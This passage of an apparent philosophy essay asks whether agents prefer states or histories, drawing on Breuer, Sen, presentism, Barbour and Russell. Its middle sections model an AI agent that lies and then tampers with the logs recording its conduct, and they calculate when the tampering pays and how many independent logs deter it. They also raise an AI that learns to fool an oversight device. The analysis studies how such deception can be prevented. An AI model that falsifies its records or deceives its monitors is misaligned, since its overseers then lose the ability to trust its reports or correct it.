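The same preference can change from state-based to history-based over time. When the woman was thirty and had just lied to her brother, her wish never to have lied was state-based relative to a description that included her memory. At seventy, she has forgotten the lie, and the same wish is history-based relative to everything she can track.

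Forgetting also affects how an agent should choose. In a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver's route has two identical exits, and at the second he can't remember whether he has passed the first, so he has to follow the same rule at both. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Always leaving is therefore worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but if he leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, he gets 4/3 on average. A driver who could see which exit he was at would have no reason to randomize.

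### What an insider can't find out

An agent inside the world can't prevent histories from merging by measuring the complete microstate and using that as its description. Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it.

Suppose a world consists of three bits, and two of them make up the observer. The world has eight states and the observer has four, so each state of the observer is compatible with two states of the world. Counting doesn't settle the matter in an infinite world, where a part can have as many states as the whole, but Breuer's proof requires only that two states of the world agree on everything about the observer and differ elsewhere. Whatever the observer concludes about the world has to be encoded in its own state, so it reaches the same conclusion in both cases and cannot tell the two states apart. This result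 holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

Breuer's theorem doesn't stop an observer from learning particular facts. If one of the observer's bits starts at 0 and then copies the third bit, the observer can read the third bit's value from its own. States in which the two bits differ are possible in principle, but they can't occur after a copy that started from 0. The observer has to know that its bit started in this ready state, just as someone reading footprints has to know that the sand was smooth.

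Breuer's result implies that if all the states of the world are possible, then in any description an agent could read off from its own condition, some different histories end with the same label. The agent could prefer one of those histories to another, and that preference would be history-based relative to the description. The distinction between preferences over states and preferences over histories therefore never disappears completely for an agent inside the world, although the histories that share a label may differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about. This is compatible with the equal scores for *U* and *u*, because an agent can calculate expected utility from probabilities without knowing the state.

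Storage imposes a tighter limit in practice. Recording the exact microstate of a quarter of a gram of water would fill about 12 billion one-terabyte drives. A rule for what to do in each microstate could take even more space. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with *n* states and *a* actions in which all possible transition rules are equally likely in advance. It proves that a deterministic policy that is optimal for a non-constant reward function provides exactly *n* log *a* bits of information about the environment, which is also the most that a table with one action per state can hold.

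A world of only 30 bits has about a billion states, so a table listing which of two actions to take in each state would need about a billion bits, far more than the world contains. The actual laws of physics aren't a random choice among all possible rules, and a short program might replace the table. But an agent inside the world can't learn a separate response to each microstate.

Simon Skade, who writes about AI alignment, gives the example of a room that was warmer on one side and has since reached an even temperature. Correlations between two parts of the gas still reflect its past, like the hidden correlations on the Kac ring. Skade notes that our minds can't keep track of these correlations, and any description we could use will leave them out.

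### Who chooses the description

One proposal is to separate outcomes only when someone could care about the difference. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested grouping two histories together if no person or other optimizing process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. Nobody cares which random sequence of twitches a robot performs, so all such sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function over outcomes can make any one sequence uniquely best. This blocks Shah's recipe without excluding history, because people care about the difference between an honest life and a dishonest one. Shah had already agreed that nobody would build a robot to perform one exact sequence of twitches, but he regarded this as a fact about people that doesn't follow from coherence.

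Simplicity might provide a standard that doesn't depend on people. In the comments on the toy theorem, dxu argued that the choice of language for describing preferences makes only a limited difference. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the shortest programs for the same preference in two programming languages, then

*L*₁ ≤ *L*₂ + *P*,

where *P* is the length of a program that translates the second language into the first. If a preference is astronomically long in one language and short in another, the translator must be astronomically long too, and no physical system could run it. In reply, keith_wynroe accepted the inequality but said that even a fairly short translator leaves room for large disagreements. If each extra bit halves a preference's prior probability, a 100-bit translator allows the two languages to disagree by a factor of about 10³⁰.

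dxu estimated that a rule of conduct, rewritten as a goal for the whole history of the universe, would take around 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ bits. This seems far too high for the translated preference *u*. A program for *u* needs only the program for *U*, the laws of physics, and an instruction to trace the final state back, so it may be only slightly longer than the laws and *U* together. The explicit list of conditions on air molecules would be enormous, as Byrnes said, but a short program can generate it. What puts *u* out of reach is the exact data and the amount of calculation it requires. A preference for short descriptions therefore wouldn't exclude it, while a limit on computation would.

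Others would use whatever concepts the agent has. An agent that cares about people can define its utility over people, and physics then affects only its beliefs about what will happen to them. When it learns about atoms, its predictions improve and its goals stay the same. This fits human beings, who had preferences long before they knew any physics. But learning can also make an agent doubt its concepts. Skade imagines an AI that values warmth, discovers that there are only moving particles, concludes that warmth doesn't exist, and stops valuing it. He expects a concept like "tree" to carry over to a new theory without much ambiguity, but thinks "happiness" could carry over in several ways.

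The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't need a fixed set of fully detailed outcomes. It assigns a desirability *D* to each proposition the agent can consider. If two propositions *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

*D*(*A* or *B*) = (*P*(*A*)*D*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*D*(*B*)) / (*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)).

The woman of seventy can give a value directly to "I have never lied" without deciding whether it describes a state or a history. If she is 60% sure it is true, and she values its being true at 10 and its being false at 0, her situation has a desirability of 6. To predict her choices, we still need to know which propositions matter to her.

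### Outcomes that include how they came about

Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that an outcome can include the process that led to it. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she may not want to rush over and take it herself. Sen calls the bare result, the guest sitting in the chair, the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes who chose the chair and how. The guest's behavior looks inconsistent if we consider only culmination outcomes, but she can rank comprehensive outcomes consistently.

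Without some limit, comprehensive outcomes lead back to Shah's recipe, since "the robot chose to twitch left" would be an outcome too. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest's two ways of getting the chair would pass this test, while two random sequences of twitches presumably wouldn't. But anyone who applies the test must already have a view about what it is rational to care about, and can't get that view from the agent's behavior alone. Thornley adds that, in practice, it may be harder to train an AI to have preferences over such complex outcomes.

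In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, a critic argued that preferences concern whole worlds, including their pasts. On this view, a decision settles which possible world is real, and the agent wants some worlds to be real more than others. The critic also thought it odd to value actions separately from the worlds in which they occur. An action is either an arbitrary label that nobody has a reason to care about or an event in the world. This seems right for an embedded agent, because its arm movements are as much a part of the world's history as their results.

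The critic's example was Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her when they arrive. If her foresight is perfect, she leaves him behind in every world where he would refuse. By paying once he is in town, he makes the world one in which she rescued him, although the rescue is already over. Byrnes had said of a similar puzzle that the people in these cases usually have ordinary desires about what happens afterward, and that decision theory is about how to satisfy them. That seems true of the hitchhiker, who may want only to be alive next week with as much money as possible.

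Every preference, whether about paperclips or lies, can count as a preference over whole worlds. Classifying preferences this way therefore lets us predict no more than classifying them by microstates does, although whole worlds are a natural choice for a theory of what agents can value.

### Relativity and the present moment

Every description of a final state also assumes a single moment at which it applies. In a forum discussion of coherence arguments, one participant argued that relativity is a reason not to define utility over states. Another replied that agents are at a much higher level of abstraction than relativity, and that if they think in terms of states, a theory of their goals should too, whatever physics implies about time. The first answered that people had accidentally built linear time into their designs for agents, and that rational agents could take more general forms.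 The second still expected agents to think in whatever way helps with the problems they usually face. People can reason about relativity even though their everyday idea of the present doesn't reflect it.

For goals on Earth, the effect is negligible. Two people who pass each other at a speed *v* disagree by *vd*/*c*² about when an event at distance *d* occurs. At walking pace, this is roughly a seventh of a nanosecond for an event on the other side of the Earth. A goal about the contents of a filing cabinet on January 1, 2050 doesn't require that much precision. A third participant said that realistic agents can't think in terms of detailed world states anyway, so they have bigger problems than relativity.

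An agent with goals on a galactic scale might need another approach. The participant who raised the objection suggested adding up local values across all of spacetime, such as how well each person's life goes. The total doesn't depend on how anyone divides spacetime into moments. It also includes lives that ended before any given date, so it is history-based relative to a description of who is alive on that date.

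## Whether caring about the past is caring about its records

A person who wants to have been honest and a person who wants a file that makes them look honest will behave alike as long as the file is accurate, but differently once they can change it.

In the comments on *Consequentialism and Corrigibility*, Byrnes considers two extreme versions of the imaginary logbook that records every event as it happens. Suppose an AI cares about what the logbook will contain on some future date. If the AI can alter the logbook, it will, and its behavior will look like the ordinary pursuit of a future goal. The same is true of his example of a ledger, which someone can alter after years of doing as they like.

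At the other extreme, the book is perfect and nobody can alter it. Byrnes thinks it then makes little sense to say the AI cares about a future state. The AI has preferences about history, and the book is a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

Real records fall between these extremes, because tampering usually takes some effort and sometimes fails. Even a book that nobody can alter may be wrong from the start if the agent acts unobserved or gives the recorder false information.

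### The price of a false entry

Suppose an agent values honesty at 10 and would gain 3 by lying. A log shows whether the agent lied. The agent can try to alter the log; the attempt lowers its payoff by 1 and succeeds with probability *p*. The table gives the expected value of each plan, depending on whether the 10 is for having told the truth, for a log that shows no lie, or for a complete microstate that follows from an honest history.

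| Plan | Agent values the fact | Agent values the log | Agent values the microstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lie and leave the log alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lie and try to alter the log | 2 | 2 + 10*p* | 2 |

An agent that values the log does best to lie and alter the log when 2 + 10*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.8, whereas one that values the fact never lies, however easy the log is to alter.

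More generally, if honesty is worth *H*, the lie gains *g* and tampering costs *c*, the agent that values the log lies when

*p* > 1 − (*g* − *c*)/*H*.

If tampering uses up at least as much value as the lie gains, it isn't worthwhile at any success rate. Raising the value of a clean log also discourages tampering. If a clean log is worth 100 instead of 10, the agent needs a success rate above 98% for tampering to be worthwhile.

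Keeping several logs is another way to deter the agent. Suppose it gets the 10 only if all of *k* independent logs show no lie. Trying to alter them all still lowers its payoff by 1 in total, and each alteration succeeds with probability 0.9, so the probability of altering them all is 0.9ᵏ. Lying and tampering is worth 11 with one log and 10.1 with two, which is still better than honesty. With three logs it is worth only 9.29, which is low enough to deter the agent. If one password opens all three, however, they are no better than a single log.

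The agent must also need every log to be clean. If it needs only a majority, its tampering succeeds about 97% of the time with three logs and more than 99.9% of the time with nine. Taking a majority protects well against random errors, but it helps a forger who usually succeeds on each log. Requiring unanimity, however, makes false accusations more likely. If each of thirty logs has a 1% chance of wrongly showing that an honest agent lied, the agent has a 26% chance of being falsely accused at least once.

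Deterrence is harder once the agent has lied. If it lied by mistake, tampering is worth 10*p* − 1 to it, so it will try whenever *p* is above 0.1. Three logs are enough to stop it from planning a lie, but it would take 22 to stop it from covering one up. An agent that values only the fact has no reason to tamper with the logs in either case.

Tampering doesn't help an agent that values the complete microstate either. Suppose the log is a single bit that reads 0 if the agent told the truth and 1 if it lied. After lying, the agent can reversibly swap the 1 for a blank 0 from another device. The log then reads 0, but the device holds a 1. The agent can transfer the 1 to something else, perhaps the heat of the room, but under reversible laws it can't bring the world to the state that honesty would have produced. It can tell that this plan scores badly without measuring the room, because it knows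 that the plan includes a lie.

In a reversible world that includes the agent, valuing the fact and valuing the complete microstate lead to the same choices. Valuing the log leads to those choices only if the agent wouldn't gain by tampering with the log.

### Valuing more than the evidence

One might object that an agent learns about the past only from records, including its own memory, so it must actually care about the records, not the past. A commenter on *Consequentialism and Corrigibility* raised a similar worry about AI, that if people use a device to check whether an AI is leaving them in control, the part of the AI that makes effective plans will treat fooling the device as another thing its plans must achieve.

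Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges each plan, as she understands it, by her own idea of saving the rainforest, not by whether it would satisfy a rainforest detector. She would turn down a machine that only made her believe she had saved it. In the same way, an agent that values honesty can reject a plan to lie and alter the log. It needs records to find out what happened, but it doesn't have to value them for their own sake.

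This explains how such an agent could work, but not how to make one. Trainers can reward only what they can detect, and an agent that values the fact behaves just like one that values the log when tampering with the log has no benefit. Byrnes also admits that Sally and a colleague might disagree about unusual cases, such as whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count. An AI whose idea of lying differs slightly from ours could likewise deceive people without tampering with a log.

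Human ideals often concern deeds rather than reputation. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes Achilles as wanting to be the bravest warrior, so he joins any battle without hesitation. If he had wanted fame, he should have first considered whether he would survive enough battles to become famous. A poet could also have made him famous even if he had never fought.

### When no evidence is left

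Suppose a man promised a dying friend that he would burn a box of letters without reading them. After the funeral he read them, then burned them and told nobody. He has since died, and no readable record shows what he did.

His friend had asked him not to read the letters. If the promise had been only about leaving no evidence, he would have kept it by carefully covering up what he did. Some people will object that the broken promise hurt nobody, and that a fact can't matter if it never affects anyone's experience. That is a claim about what is worth caring about. It doesn't show that people who care about the promise really care about evidence, since they know there isn't any.

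Nobody can now change whether the man read the letters, so a preference about it no longer guides any choice. Such preferences can still guide a choice that lies ahead. Suppose two patients play cards while they wait for a drug that will erase their memory of the past hour. One of them could look at the other's hand, and no record of it would survive the drug. The drug alters the record with certainty and at no loss to the player. With the same numbers as before, cheating is therefore worth 13 to a player who values surviving records, and playing fairly is worth 10. For a player who values fair play itself, cheating is worth only 3.

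Some forgotten facts seem to matter more than others. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in the hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had the ten hours yesterday, although that means more pain in total. They seem to care much less about their own pain once it is over. But if a surgeon had caused the pain out of cruelty, the surgeon would still be guilty even if the patient forgot it.

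In a reversible world, all these events still leave traces in the complete microstate. In a world where histories merge, like the Game of Life, they might leave none, and then only a preference about what actually happened would give the player a reason to be fair.

### A famous pen and a princess's dress

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about the value of objects. Many have followed G. E. Moore in thinking that if a thing is valuable for its own sake, its value must come from its internal properties, such as its shape or color. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) disagree in *A Distinction in Value*. One of their examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people may value for its own sake simply because it was hers. They say the same of an original work of art, whose value depends partly on who made it.

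The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake, even though its important use is long past, and that the world would be worse without it. A perfect copy would write just as well but lack this value.

Suppose a thief swaps the pen for a copy that matches it atom for atom and leaves the museum label in place. The swap matters to a visitor who cares about the pen's origin, but not to one who cares only about the label. The two pens have the same internal state, so examining them won't show which one Lincoln used. In a reversible world, that information still exists outside the pens, for example in the thief's memory and the air of the museum. The complete present state of the world therefore distinguishes the original from the copy, even though the complete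 internal states of the pens don't.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that even if a wish to feel connected to Diana helps explain why people value the dress, it doesn't follow that they value it only as a means to that feeling. They also distinguish the features we value a thing for from whatever makes those features important, which on some theories is our own desires. Similarly, whether a chess move is legal depends on the position on the board, but only because of the conventions of the game.

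The same distinction applies to memories. If nobody remembered Diana, nobody would treasure her dress, so its value to people may depend on records in their brains. But they treasure it because she owned it, not because they remember that she did.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that neither the pen nor Diana's dress is valuable for its own sake. On Kagan's account, the pen is valuable because it was a means to something good. Its value therefore derives from the value of what it brought about, whereas a thing that is valuable for its own sake shouldn't derive its value from the value of something else. The dress's value depends on the value of Diana's life in the same way, since it would be different if she had been a villain. Tucker concludes that both objects have sentimental value instead.

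Tucker may be right about the kind of value involved, but sentimental value also depends on origin. Someone who keeps their grandmother's ring would not want an identical ring in its place, even if the whole family believed the replacement was the original. So the examples still count against the idea that people care only about records.

### If the past is only what it left behind

More radically, perhaps a past event is no longer a fact once every trace of it has gone.

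The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz defended this view in *On Determinism*, first given as a lecture in 1922. He held that if nothing in the present settles whether an event will happen, it is neither true nor false now that it will. He treated the past the same way. Once all the effects of an event have ended, so that even an omniscient mind couldn't infer it from the present, we can say only that it was possible, not that it happened. Łukasiewicz found this comforting, because moments of suffering and guilt might eventually disappear from reality as well as from memory.

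His view resembles some forms of presentism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the claim that it is always the case that only present things exist. Presentists need to explain what makes it true that dinosaurs existed if neither the dinosaurs nor their time exists now. In *The Truth About the Past and the Future*, Markosian (2012) appeals to indeterministic laws of nature and to a theory of meaning in which both past and future can branch.

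On one common theory of this kind, a sentence about the past is true if it holds on every branch that could have led to the present. Suppose the whole world is the counter that moves up or down at random and now stands at 7. "It was at an even number a second ago" is true because it holds on both branches, through 6 and through 8. "It was at 6 a second ago" holds on only one, so it is neither true nor false. If someone wants the counter to have been at 6 a second ago, there is no fact about whether that preference is satisfied.

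This view has the advantage of treating the past and the future alike. If having several possible futures means that none is true yet, it is fair to ask why several possible pasts should be different. In *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, Woleński also denies that we are justified in assuming that every past state of affairs is determined.

But if erasing every effect of a lie also erases the fact that it was told, as this view holds, an agent that values the fact of its honesty could satisfy its preference by lying and then erasing all the effects. With the earlier numbers, it would plan a lie whenever it had more than an 80% chance of removing every trace. Under reversible laws it has no chance, because some trace always survives. Under other laws it might succeed, and the view would then imply that a perfect cover-up makes a person innocent. Many people would take this as a reason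 to reject the view, though Łukasiewicz apparently wouldn't have.

Other presentists try to keep every truth about the past by grounding it in something present. According to Ingthorsson (2017), the logician Arthur Prior wasn't sure what makes such truths true, and allowed that it might be the whole world. Torrengo, in *The grounding problem and presentist explanations*, lists more unusual candidates, including "ersatz times", which are abstract stand-ins for past moments, and "uninstantiated haecceities". A haecceity is the property of being one particular individual, such as Lincoln, and on this proposal the property still exists when the individual doesn't.

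If presentists of this kind are right, caring about the past means caring about something present other than its records. Burning the letters doesn't remove the haecceity of the man who read them or change the abstract stand-in for that evening, and forgery can't alter these things any more than it can alter the past.

Another argument for presentism is that, under the laws of nature, what happens next seems to depend only on the present. If a book is on the table now, how it got there doesn't affect what happens next. Even if this is true, it concerns prediction rather than preference. A copy of Lincoln's pen would write exactly like the original, but people would still prefer the original.

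### Time capsules and a world five minutes old

While discussing Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory, the physicist John Bell observed that we have no direct access to the past, only to memories and records, which are present phenomena. He thought the theory's followers didn't need to connect the present to one particular past, since present memories would account for everything we observe. But *Rememberances, Mementos, and Time-Capsules*, by Ismael, quotes his verdict that replacing the past by memories is "a radical solipsism". Ordinary solipsism replaces everything outside a person's head with that person's impressions, and Bell thought this theory extended the replacement to the past. Nobody can refute solipsism, he said, but someone who took such a theory seriously could hardly take anything else seriously.

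The physicist Julian Barbour recommends something similar. In *The End of Time* (1999), he claims that time doesn't exist and that there are only "Nows", each an arrangement of everything in the universe. If the universe consisted of three particles, each triangle they could form would be a Now, and there would be no time in which one triangle followed another. Some Nows contain many structures, such as layers of rock and patterns of connections in brains, that fit together as if they were records of a single past. Barbour calls these Nows time capsules.

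He suggests that even the experience of motion may come from one brain arrangement that encodes several positions of an object at once. He also conjectures that the quantum theory of the whole universe gives time capsules a high probability, which would explain why we seem to have a history. He saw no way to test the idea directly by experiment.

If Barbour is right that there is no past, a wish never to have lied can't be about the past. It still needn't be about a log. Two Nows could both contain a clean log but differ in the forger's pocket device, which is blank in the first and holds a 1 in the second. Someone could prefer the first Now, although it is hard to say what choosing it would mean in a world where nothing happens.

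Ismael asks why Barbour needs more than one time capsule, since each already contains all the evidence of a history. If there were only one, its history would have the same gaps as its records. Suppose we prepare a radioactive atom and, five seconds later, detect the particle it emitted. If nothing in the present shows exactly when the atom emitted the particle, there would be no exact moment when it did, though it would still have done so during those five seconds. By the same reasoning, there might be no fact about whether the man read his friend's letters.

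An example from Bertrand Russell shows why many people resist this conclusion. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he pointed out that it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Fossils and history books would have appeared along with the memories. A widow in such a world would have memories and photographs of a forty-year marriage that never took place. If caring about the past meant caring about records, she would have no reason to prefer a real marriage to one that exists only in records. Most people would prefer the real one, even if they could never find out which they had.

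The example also shows that two worlds can share a complete microstate but have different pasts. The young world could match an old one in every particle, so tracing its present state backward under the laws would recover a marriage that never took place. Translating preferences about history into preferences about final states usually excludes this case, because it assumes that the laws held throughout the period the agent cares about. A forger who works within the laws therefore can't produce the preferred microstate without the preferred history, but a world that began recently could have that microstate without that history.

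Russell himself thought such hypotheses were logically tenable but uninteresting. Ismael reports that Butterfield (2001), discussing Barbour's book in *The End of Time?*, points out that we don't have to accept the doctrine that we know the past only through records. Ismael agrees, but thinks our physical theories lead to that doctrine, because they imply that we learn about distant places and times only through what reaches us here and now. We can check a record only against other records, so no test of their reliability is completely independent. But Ismael compares memory to perception, since both are physical processes that carry information from somewhere else. We have reason to doubt a particular memory or photograph if something has interfered with the process that made it, but to doubt all of them we would need an unusual theory about how records form.

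Ismael thinks quantum mechanics may provide one. In classical physics, a footprint can only have come from earlier events that the laws connect with it, but in quantum mechanics, the result of a single measurement doesn't generally show what state the system was in beforehand. Ismael therefore says that quantum mechanics replaces the memories of classical physics with mere mementos. This is a serious problem for inferring an earlier quantum state, but much less so for ordinary events such as a marriage, which leave many records in their surroundings.

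The age of the world doesn't affect what the widow should do next, whatever she should believe about her marriage. Lying tomorrow wouldn't change the world's age, and the lie would be real even if the world began five minutes ago.
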